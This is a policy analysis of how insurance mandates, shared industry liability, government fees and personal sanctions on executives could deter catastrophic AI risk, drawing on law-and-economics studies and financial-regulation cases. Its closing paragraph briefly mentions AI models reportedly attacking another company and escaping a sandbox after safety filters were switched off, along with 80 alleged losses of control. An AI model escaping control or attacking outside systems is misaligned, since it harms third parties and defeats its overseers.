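If insurers can't observe care, either compulsory insurance or a minimum asset requirement may be better. In one of Shavell's examples, the possible harm is $100. Some people have $20 and others have $50, and a precaution costing $2.49 lowers the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. People with $50 take the precaution because it saves them an expected $2.50. People with $20 don't, so lawmakers would like to keep them out of the activity, which they can do by requiring $50 in assets.

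An insurance requirement would have to be about $87 to keep them out. People with $50 would then need to buy at least $37 of cover. The premium would leave them with about $46 to lose, so the precaution would save them only about $2.32, and they would stop taking it. Small changes to these numbers could change the result, and the effect would be tiny for a rare catastrophe. But the example shows how a mandate can backfire if the insurer knows nothing about its customers' conduct.

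In that model, care changes only the probability of harm. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) instead studies care that changes the size of the harm, and finds that the best policy could be to ban people who can't pay in full from the activity.

For the richest AI developers, an asset rule would either change nothing or be very hard to meet. The developer in the worked example would have to raise another $100 billion from investors before the safeguard was worth buying. Equivalent insurance would cost a developer with the safeguard $100 million a year, if anyone sold it at a fair price.

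Shavell adds that neither kind of requirement is usually desirable when a company's victims are its own customers. Customers who know about a risk will pay less for the product, so the company already has a reason to reduce the risk. This argument is weak for chatbot users who can't judge the risk, but it is still a reason for lawmakers to concentrate on harm to outsiders.

### Oil and gas producers in Texas

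The best evidence that compulsory insurance can change behaviour comes from the oil and gas industry. In 2001 Texas began requiring producers to buy private insurance for environmental damage they might be unable to pay for. Insurers based their prices on each company's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the rule's effects. The rule applied to each company when it next renewed its annual licence. The study's online appendix separates the smallest 80% of companies from the largest 20%. If small companies had been taking risks because bankruptcy protected them, they should have had to change the most.

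Small producers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often after the change, while large producers broke them about as often as before. Many small companies also produced less, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, but Boomhower thinks it may have been costing society more than it was worth.

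This supports Shavell's theory, since the mandate worked mainly on the companies that could least afford to pay for damage. The finding may be less useful for frontier AI, because Texan insurers could look up a driller's past violations and knew roughly what a leaking well would cost. Frontier developers are also much richer than small drillers, and the large drillers in the study barely reacted.

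Texas also shows the effect of lawmakers requiring too little cover. Plugging and cleaning up the state's wells could cost $37.9 billion, but Texas holds only $565 million in bonds, about 1.5% of that, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the state had over 12,000 abandoned wells with no solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier.

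Many old wells pass to smaller companies before anyone has to pay for plugging them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue American wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue companies, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI developer might similarly sell an old and risky model to a company with few assets. An insurance mandate would therefore have to apply to whoever runs the model and require the same cover after a sale.

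### What insurers will cover

The worked example needs at least $100 billion of cover, but Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide at most $20 billion for one company. He bases this on the largest existing policies, which are each in the low billions, though a few companies hold several. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses, so a single $400 billion claim would use up more than a third of it.

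Even $20 billion is probably optimistic for AI. Insurers have nearly seventy years of experience with nuclear power and still offer only $500 million per plant. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer an AI developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. He thinks they would probably refuse to cover more than $500 million.

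In the worked example, the fair premium without the safeguard is 0.2% of the cover, so these insurers would be charging at least 30 times as much. A high price could strengthen the developer's incentive to buy the safeguard. At 6%, $20 billion of cover would cost $1.2 billion a year, and a 9% discount for having the safeguard would save the developer $108 million. That saving, together with the risk to the developer's own assets, would make the safeguard worth buying. But the fair premium is only $40 million, and having to pay $1.2 billion could force the developer to abandon useful models.

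Existing policies cover much less. Trout says they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the main ways an AI system might cause a catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for building an AI insurance market, reports that since January 2026 standard policy forms have also let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. State regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed.

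Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI failures, with payouts of up to $50 million. In the worked example, $50 million of cover would add just $50,000 a year to the safeguard's value.

Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Three companies provide the models for more than 80% of business AI use, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of policyholders. Trout and colleagues advise insurers that cover businesses using AI to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, at least for now. If insurers follow that advice, a business harmed by such a failure will have to rely on whatever the model's developer can pay.

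### A narrow mandate with high limits

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has an interest in AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research. He opposes a broad mandate that would make many companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and learn about the risk only as claims came in. The largest developers would comply through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to be stricter than it wants.

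Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions, from an insurer with a strong credit rating. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through captives.

No insurer would offer this today, so Trout would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk in a joint pool. He prefers a mutual because its members would know the technology, could lend it their engineers, and would get back any surplus. A single specialised insurer would also have more reason to pay for safety research, since competitors couldn't use the results to take its customers.

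The weakness of this plan is that the cover is too small. In the worked example, $2 billion of cover at a fair premium adds only $2 million a year to the safeguard's value. An independent insurer might still refuse to cover a developer without the safeguard, because the developer would bear the expense. But each member of a mutual would be agreeing to spend $200 million a year to save the group $2 million in expected claims.

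Trout would answer that developers have other reasons to police each other, such as the damage one company's accident would do to all the others' reputations. Nuclear companies have long run a successful mutual insurer for similar reasons. If he is right, the mandate would work mainly by creating an organisation that inspects developers and can withhold the insurance they need to operate, and the premium would matter much less.

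The liability rule would also affect such an insurer's incentives. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company's precautions with those of the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could limit its claims by keeping the industry's safety standards low. Under strict liability, it would have to pay regardless of those standards, so Trout thinks strict liability suits insurance better.

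*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) describes Weil's proposal to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. This requirement would apply to a small company with a dangerous model, whereas the fines in the state laws would not. Weil would reserve punitive damages for risks that nobody will insure.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

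The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can do any of this well. According to Trout, they argue that cyber insurers have struggled to judge how secure a particular company is, and that premiums depend heavily on easily checked facts such as the company's size and sector. AI insurers would find this even harder, because the technology is newer and most of the experts work for the developers.

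The objection is serious because the benefit in the worked example depends on the insurer charging a firm less if it adopts the safeguard. If the premium depends only on revenue, $100 billion of cover does not encourage the firm to adopt it.

Trout replies that insurers don't need an exact price to demand a precaution. Many cyber insurers require customers to use a second login step as well as a password, and an AI insurer could require particular defences against hacking. Even a crude premium would make it more expensive to run risky models on a large scale. He also points out that a government agency would find the risk just as hard to estimate.

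These replies are convincing for simple precautions that an insurer can verify, but less so for the safeguards that matter most in a catastrophe, because nobody has enough experience to say which of those work. Trout's own review of past disasters found that insurers coped fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with dangers they hadn't considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

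Trout and colleagues accept that private insurers can't cover the largest AI disasters. They think the market could, with difficulty, cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses, they propose further layers of cover from a developers' mutual, investors and the government, somewhat like the pooled cover for American nuclear reactors. The investors would buy catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, so most of the money for an extreme loss would have to come from the government.

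Trout and three of his co-authors on this proposal work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The other co-authors include Weil, one person each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and people from universities, research institutes, the insurance broker Aon, and insurers such as QBE and Generali. The authors do not all endorse every claim, and they do not speak for their employers. But many work for businesses that would benefit from a larger insurance market, which is a reason to be cautious about their forecast that cover for businesses using AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030.

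### Making other developers pay the rest

Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay what the liable developer can't. The idea comes from state guaranty funds, through which American insurers pay a failed insurer's customers. A formula would divide the bill according to each developer's risk, based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

Suppose five equally risky developers have $100 billion each, and one causes a $500 billion catastrophe. It and the other four each pay $100 billion, which compensates the victims in full but ruins all five companies. A pandemic that cost $16 trillion would also ruin them, and its victims would get about 3 cents for each dollar of harm.

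The rule does not directly change what the first developer has to lose, so its safeguard is still worth only $100 million a year to it. But the safeguard is now worth the same amount to each of the other four developers. Together they would gain $400 million, so they could pay the whole $200 million cost and still benefit, though each would prefer the others to pay.

Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, letting outside auditors check them, and sharing tools that make models easier to control. At present, a developer that invents such a tool bears the cost while its rivals get much of the benefit. Under shared liability, it would also gain when its rivals used the tool. Developers might also form a mutual insurer that charged riskier members more.

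This would require competitors to cooperate closely, which antitrust law may forbid. A court would normally weigh the benefits of a safety agreement against any harm to competition, and Friedman thinks a genuine one would probably survive. He suggests writing an exemption into the law to remove the doubt. Legislators would need to draft it narrowly, because developers could also use an agreement on delaying risky releases to keep prices high or shut out a new company. Developers would also have to show each other enough of their work to prove that they were careful, while hiding the parts that gave them an advantage.

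If the formula for dividing the bill depends on computing power and revenue, a developer can't reduce its share by installing the safeguard. It could do so under a formula based on risk scores. If none of the five had the safeguard and installing it halved a developer's score, the first to install it would cut its share of another's shortfall from a quarter to a seventh, or from $100 billion to about $57 billion. With a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe at each of the other four, that would save it about $343 million a year on average. The saving would shrink as the others followed, and someone would have to measure risk well enough to set the scores.

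Shared liability could also encourage carelessness if developers expected their rivals to rescue them. Friedman's main protection is to make the responsible company pay everything it can before the others pay anything. He sees a possible exception for a company whose collapse would be dangerous, for example because a less careful company might buy its models. In that case the others could pay earlier, as a loan to the company.

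### The state as the last insurer

Governments usually end up paying for part of a disaster, whether or not they promised to. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism. Banks required insurance for their loans, so airlines grounded planes and builders halted large projects until the federal government stepped in, according to Trout and colleagues. The programme that followed backs private terrorism insurance without charging for the support in advance, and there is some evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

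Trout proposed a fee on large training runs as an alternative to Weil's punitive damages. The fee would pay for the government's protection in advance. In the worked example, a private insurer might cover the first $20 billion beyond the developer's own assets, and the state the remaining $380 billion. A fair yearly charge for the state's part would be $760 million without the safeguard and $380 million with it. The developer would then have the full incentive to buy the safeguard.

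Past schemes have not charged this way. For covering a reactor, the American government once charged a fixed amount per unit of the plant's maximum power, so an owner could pay less only by building a smaller plant.

The expert survey behind Trout's fee would include people at the developers. To encourage honesty, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If most of the others are honest, an expert earns the most on average by being honest too. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so the government would ignore answers from a company's own experts when setting that company's fee. It would also fine experts who colluded and make sure that independent experts were a large majority.

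The method encourages experts to give their real opinions, but those opinions may still be wrong. The survey questions matter too. In Trout's sample question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on that estimate would be the same whether or not the developer used the safeguard, much like the old reactor fee. To reward the safeguard, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions, which most independent experts know little about.

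Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the usual matching formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. Developers would therefore have a reason to support research that helps the whole industry, though they might also try to collect the extra money by funding each other's projects.

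None of these arrangements can insure against human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Shared liability would add no deterrence, because the other developers would die too. A government fee could still deter, because developers pay it in advance. But on the figures in Extinction Bounties, the fee for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $82 billion, more than the developer's annual revenue. Charging that much would amount to a ban, so for such risks lawmakers would do better to decide directly which models to allow.

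## Sanctions on individuals

Even if lawmakers ban a model, someone at the developer has to decide to switch it off. A penalty on the company influences that person only through what the company can do to its staff, such as withholding bonuses or dismissing people. If the company couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway, it may not want careful staff. Even if a fine makes the company want to comply, a manager may still gain from a breach when the fine comes years later and shareholders bear it.

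Suppose the developer in the worked example faces a $1 billion fine for leaving out the safeguard. With a 25% chance of detection, it would lose an expected $250 million to save $200 million, so its shareholders want the safeguard. But the head of product will get a $5 million bonus if a new model launches this quarter, and installing the safeguard would delay the launch. If she leaves it out and a regulator discovers this two years later, the shareholders will pay the fine, and she may already work somewhere else.

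### When dismissal is not enough

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked why the state should punish employees when it can already make their employer pay. In their example, an employee can cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee is careful. Being careful takes effort equivalent to $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth the effort.

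The company pays for every accident and wants careful staff, but the most it can do after an accident is withhold the employee's wages of about $32,000. Care makes the employee 3 percentage points more likely to keep those wages, which is worth less than $1,000, so they don't take care. If the state can take another $100,000, an accident costs the employee about $133,000 and care is worth $4,000 to them. Polinsky and Shavell think the state can collect more than an employer because the threat of jail for not paying gives people a strong reason to borrow the money.

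The company also benefits. Its employees demand higher pay for the risk of a fine, but accidents become so much rarer that its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would also subtract the employee's fine from what the company owes, so that their combined payments equal the harm. Raising the company's penalty above the harm would usually achieve little, because the company is already doing what it can. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the company might respond to a higher penalty by monitoring staff more closely, or by paying them so well that they would not want to lose their jobs.

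This analysis assumes that the company wants its staff to take care. A developer that could pay for only a fifth of the damage from a catastrophe wants less care than society does, so the state may have to discipline staff when the company does not want to. The state may also have to discipline a founder who controls the company, since nobody inside it can.

### How large each sanction must be

Personal sanctions follow the same rule as company fines, so the smallest loss that would deter the head of product is her $5 million bonus divided by the 0.25 chance of being caught, or $20 million. If the company took back only the bonus when it caught her, her expected loss would be $1.25 million, and she would still come out $3.75 million ahead on average.

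A fine on the head of product can't exceed what she owns. If that is $8 million, the largest possible fine has an expected cost of $2 million, and it would deter her only if the chance of detection were above 62.5%. In practice, regulators seek much smaller fines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) bases personal fines on income. Mondaq's *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings* describes a breach that the FCA rated 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, for which it set the fine at 10% of his relevant income. Fuenmayor has challenged the decision before a tribunal. A breach rated 5 normally leads to a fine of 40%. If the head of product earned $6 million including the bonus, a 40% fine would be $2.4 million, with an expected cost of $600,000.

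Forfeiture of pay is easier to collect, because the company still holds the money. The developer could withhold $20 million of her pay and shares for several years and cancel it if a breach came to light. The delay matters as much as the amount. If a hidden breach has a 10% chance of emerging each year, a three-year delay gives a 27% chance of catching it in time. A one-year delay gives only a 10% chance, so the forfeiture would have to be $50 million to provide similar deterrence. Company shares are a poor choice here, because a catastrophe could make them worthless before anyone cancelled them.

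An executive can lose far more in forfeited pay than in fines. According to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*, a British tribunal ruled in 2025 on recklessness and the duty to be candid with the regulator in the case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. He was fined £1.1 million, but Barclays had withheld £17.8 million of his bonuses and shares.

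An industry ban costs a person the difference between what they can earn inside the industry and outside it. If a head of product earns $4 million a year more in AI than she could elsewhere, a five-year ban costs her about $20 million. The same ban would cost an executive who is about to retire almost nothing. Unlike a fine, a ban also keeps a reckless person away from dangerous models.

Prison can deter people who don't own enough to pay the right fine. *Structure of Penalties* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) describes it as a second-best alternative when a person's assets or a legal limit make fines too small. If the head of product pays $8 million and would give up $6 million to avoid each year in prison, an expected sentence of two years would bring her total loss to $20 million. No court could measure the $6 million figure. Prison is also expensive for the state, and society loses the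 prisoner's work.

Polinsky and Shavell would reduce this cost by punishing employees only if they fell below a required standard of care. As with a negligence rule for companies, employees who meet the standard face no risk of punishment, so the threat may work without anyone going to prison. The company would still pay for accidents regardless of fault, so that the price of its product reflects the remaining risk of accidents.

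### When the company pays the penalty

A company can cancel a personal sanction by promising to reimburse it, which lawyers call indemnity. If the developer promised to cover the head of product's $20 million forfeiture, the promise would cost an expected $5 million a year. That is trivial beside the $200 million saved, if the company itself faces a fine of only $1 million. Doubling her bonus would have the same effect, because the smallest forfeiture that deters her would then rise to $40 million.

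Polinsky and Shavell would allow indemnity and insurance as long as the company and the employee together pay for the whole harm. The company then has no reason to encourage carelessness. But because fines are low and assets are limited, AI developers would pay much less than the whole harm. Lawmakers who want personal sanctions to deter AI executives should therefore forbid companies to reimburse them, at least for deliberate or reckless breaches.

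British financial firms may not pay the fines that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on their staff, or insure staff against them. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an executive's fine if the executive acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. Directors' insurance commonly excludes fines and proven deliberate wrongdoing but pays legal fees until a court has decided the case. A prison sentence can't be transferred to an employer, though the employer can compensate the person generously afterwards.

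### Britain's senior managers regime

Britain introduced the best-known system of personal accountability for banks in 2016 and later extended it to most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area. The regulators can fine or ban a manager who does not.

Carlos Abarca's case is fairly similar to a failed AI release. He was chief information officer of the bank TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The system failed at once and disrupted every branch. According to the Bank of England, Abarca had assured the board, without obtaining enough evidence, that the main supplier was ready. The Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling, which was 0.17% of the £48.65 million that TSB paid.

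Such penalties are rare. The FCA opened 34 investigations involving senior managers in the regime's first four and a half years (FCA, 2020). According to later FCA figures, of 30 investigations closed between 2022 and 2024, two ended in a fine or public censure, none in a ban, and 28 in no formal action. Enforcement has since picked up a little, with seven new cases against senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, according to the law firm Ashurst.

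Many of the 28 may have done nothing wrong. But if the head of product believed that a breach had a 25% chance of leading to an investigation, and that only 2 in 30 investigations lead to a penalty, she would put her chance of punishment at about 1.7%. The forfeiture needed to deter her would then rise from $20 million to $300 million.

Official reviews of the regime have been positive. About 95% of the 120 firms that the PRA surveyed in 2020 said it had a good effect on behaviour, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the sample was under a tenth of the firms the PRA supervised. The surveyed firms were also giving an opinion to their own regulator, and nobody checked whether they took fewer risks.

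The government is now simplifying the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) aims to halve the burden on firms while keeping senior managers accountable. Much of that burden comes from a separate rule that firms must certify less senior staff as fit for their jobs every year. Large firms reported carrying out thousands of these assessments without clear benefit. By July 2026, a bill to remove the rule from statute had reached its committee stage in the House of Lords, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). An AI law could avoid this burden by covering only the few people who decide on safeguards and releases.

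Under Britain's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, a senior manager can also be guilty of a crime if they took a decision, or failed to prevent one, knowing that it might cause a bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The crime applies only if the bank fails, so a manager who takes the same risk at a bank that survives has not committed it. Because the crime requires awareness of the risk, it also gives managers a reason not to ask about risks.

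### American executives in court

Under American food and drug law, executives gain no legal protection from not asking about violations. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, after inspectors twice found rodents in a warehouse. Park, who was fined $250, had delegated the cleaning to others. The Court held that an executive commits a crime if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so, even if they did not take part in it. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

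Courts have used this rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, to send people to prison. In 2010 eggs from a company run by Jack DeCoster and his son Peter infected at least 1,900 people with salmonella. Both men pleaded guilty, though prosecutors did not claim they knew the eggs were contaminated. Each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the prison terms in 2016, noting the trial judge's finding that the DeCosters knew or should have known about the unsanitary conditions.

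Prosecutors had to prove that Don Blankenship, chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy, acted with intent. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Inspectors had cited the mine for hundreds of violations, and Blankenship had received daily reports of them. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully break mine-safety standards. He received the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

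Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, was paid nearly $18 million in 2009, so his fine equalled about five days' earnings. A Delaware court had also held that Massey and its new owner must keep paying his legal costs. The jury acquitted him of misleading investors and regulators about safety. Convictions on those charges could have brought his maximum sentence to 30 years, so he faced far more prison time for lying about safety than for neglecting it. The fraud sentencing guideline creates a similar distortion, because investors' losses increase a sentence more readily than danger to the public does.

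### Evidence that personal liability changes behaviour

Prosecutions like these are too few to show whether the threat prevents accidents. Deaths in American coal mining fell from 48 in 2010 to 8 in 2016, but coal production also fell by about a third, and the government tightened its inspections after the explosion.

Better evidence comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), which studied New England bankers between 1867 and 1880, when changes in the law protected some married couples' property from the husband's creditors. The protection applied only to couples who married after the change, so otherwise similar bankers had different amounts to lose. Banks whose managers had the protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest among bankers with rich wives.

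This supports the basic theory, because people took more risk when less of their own money was at stake. It is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, because a New England banker could expect to see a financial crisis during his career, while an AI executive may reasonably expect to retire before a disaster with a yearly chance of 0.2%. Personal liability for AI will probably work better if it applies as soon as a breach occurs, whether or not a disaster follows.

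### What AI laws provide

None of the main AI safety laws penalizes executives or employees who cause their company to break its safety duties. The three state laws fine only the company. Developers' filings in New York will name owners and contacts, but being named does not make anyone liable. The EU's AI Act could apply to an individual who supplied an AI system in their own name, but it does not fine a company's directors or staff.

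Early versions of California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, which is a crime. Legislators replaced the perjury penalty with a civil one before passing the bill, but a senior officer would still have had to sign the compliance statement.

Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement in its June 2026 framework. Each developer would name the corporate officer primarily accountable for carrying out its safety plan and certify every year that it had followed the plan. The framework proposes civil penalties for a materially false certificate but no sanction for the officer. Disciplining the officer would therefore be left to the company, the weakness that Polinsky and Shavell identified.

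Personal accountability may matter more when companies are racing each other. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, suggests that personal accountability could stop firms in a technological arms race from treating regulatory penalties as a price worth paying. Executives at the developer in the worked example might accept an $800 million fine, about six days' revenue, to release a model first, but they would probably think harder about a five-year ban.

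### Objections and how to meet them

A company might protect its leaders by naming someone junior as the accountable officer. An engineer who ran the tests is also easy to identify, while the executive who set the deadline may have put nothing in writing. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring the accountable officer to have the power to delay a release and pay for safeguards, and by making the chief executive responsible if nobody else has that power. Staff without that power should face sanctions only for their own deliberate acts, such as falsifying a test.

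Personal sanctions also give executives a reason to hide breaches. The company might want to report a breach in return for a lower fine, but the executive who signs the report could lose everything in her deferred account. The self-reporting rule for companies can also be applied to individuals. If a hidden breach cost the head of product $24 million, she would expect to lose $6 million by staying silent. A penalty between $5 million and $6 million for confessing promptly would still deter the breach, but she would be better off reporting it than hiding it. Other employees also need a protected way to report without going through her.

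The threat of personal penalties may lead cautious people to refuse the job. Firms told HM Treasury that Britain's rules put off foreign candidates for senior posts, particularly Americans. Polinsky and Shavell warn that mistaken findings of fault can make employees overcautious, as they do companies. Higher pay can solve part of this problem. If a careful officer faced a 2% chance each year of wrongly losing $20 million, an extra $400,000 a year would cover the expected loss, and a frontier developer could easily afford it. People who dislike risk would want more, and few would risk wrongful imprisonment for any sum, which is a good reason to reserve prison for knowing or reckless breaches and to require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

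Hindsight makes such mistakes more likely, and after a disaster the public will want someone to blame. Basing the sanction on what the officer knew and did, and not on the number of deaths, avoids most of these problems. Prosecutors could then also bring the case before anyone was hurt, while the evidence was fresh.

The hardest objection is that nobody may have controlled what an AI system did. The Mills Review expects "reasonable steps" to become harder to demonstrate once AI acts by itself and people only monitor it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators have always assumed that the people responsible can foresee and control the risks. It proposes dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system, according to what each knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells AI systems, helped fund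 the research.

As far as anyone knows, no person told the models to attack another company in the Hugging Face hack. But people at OpenAI decided to switch off the safety filters and rely on that sandbox. A court could ask whether those people were reckless, given what they knew. An officer could fairly call the first escape unforeseeable, but not the last of the 80 losses of control that Bonta alleges. If developers had to log each loss of control and send the log to a named officer, prosecutors could prove what that officer knew, and the officer would have much less reason to avoid asking about such incidents.
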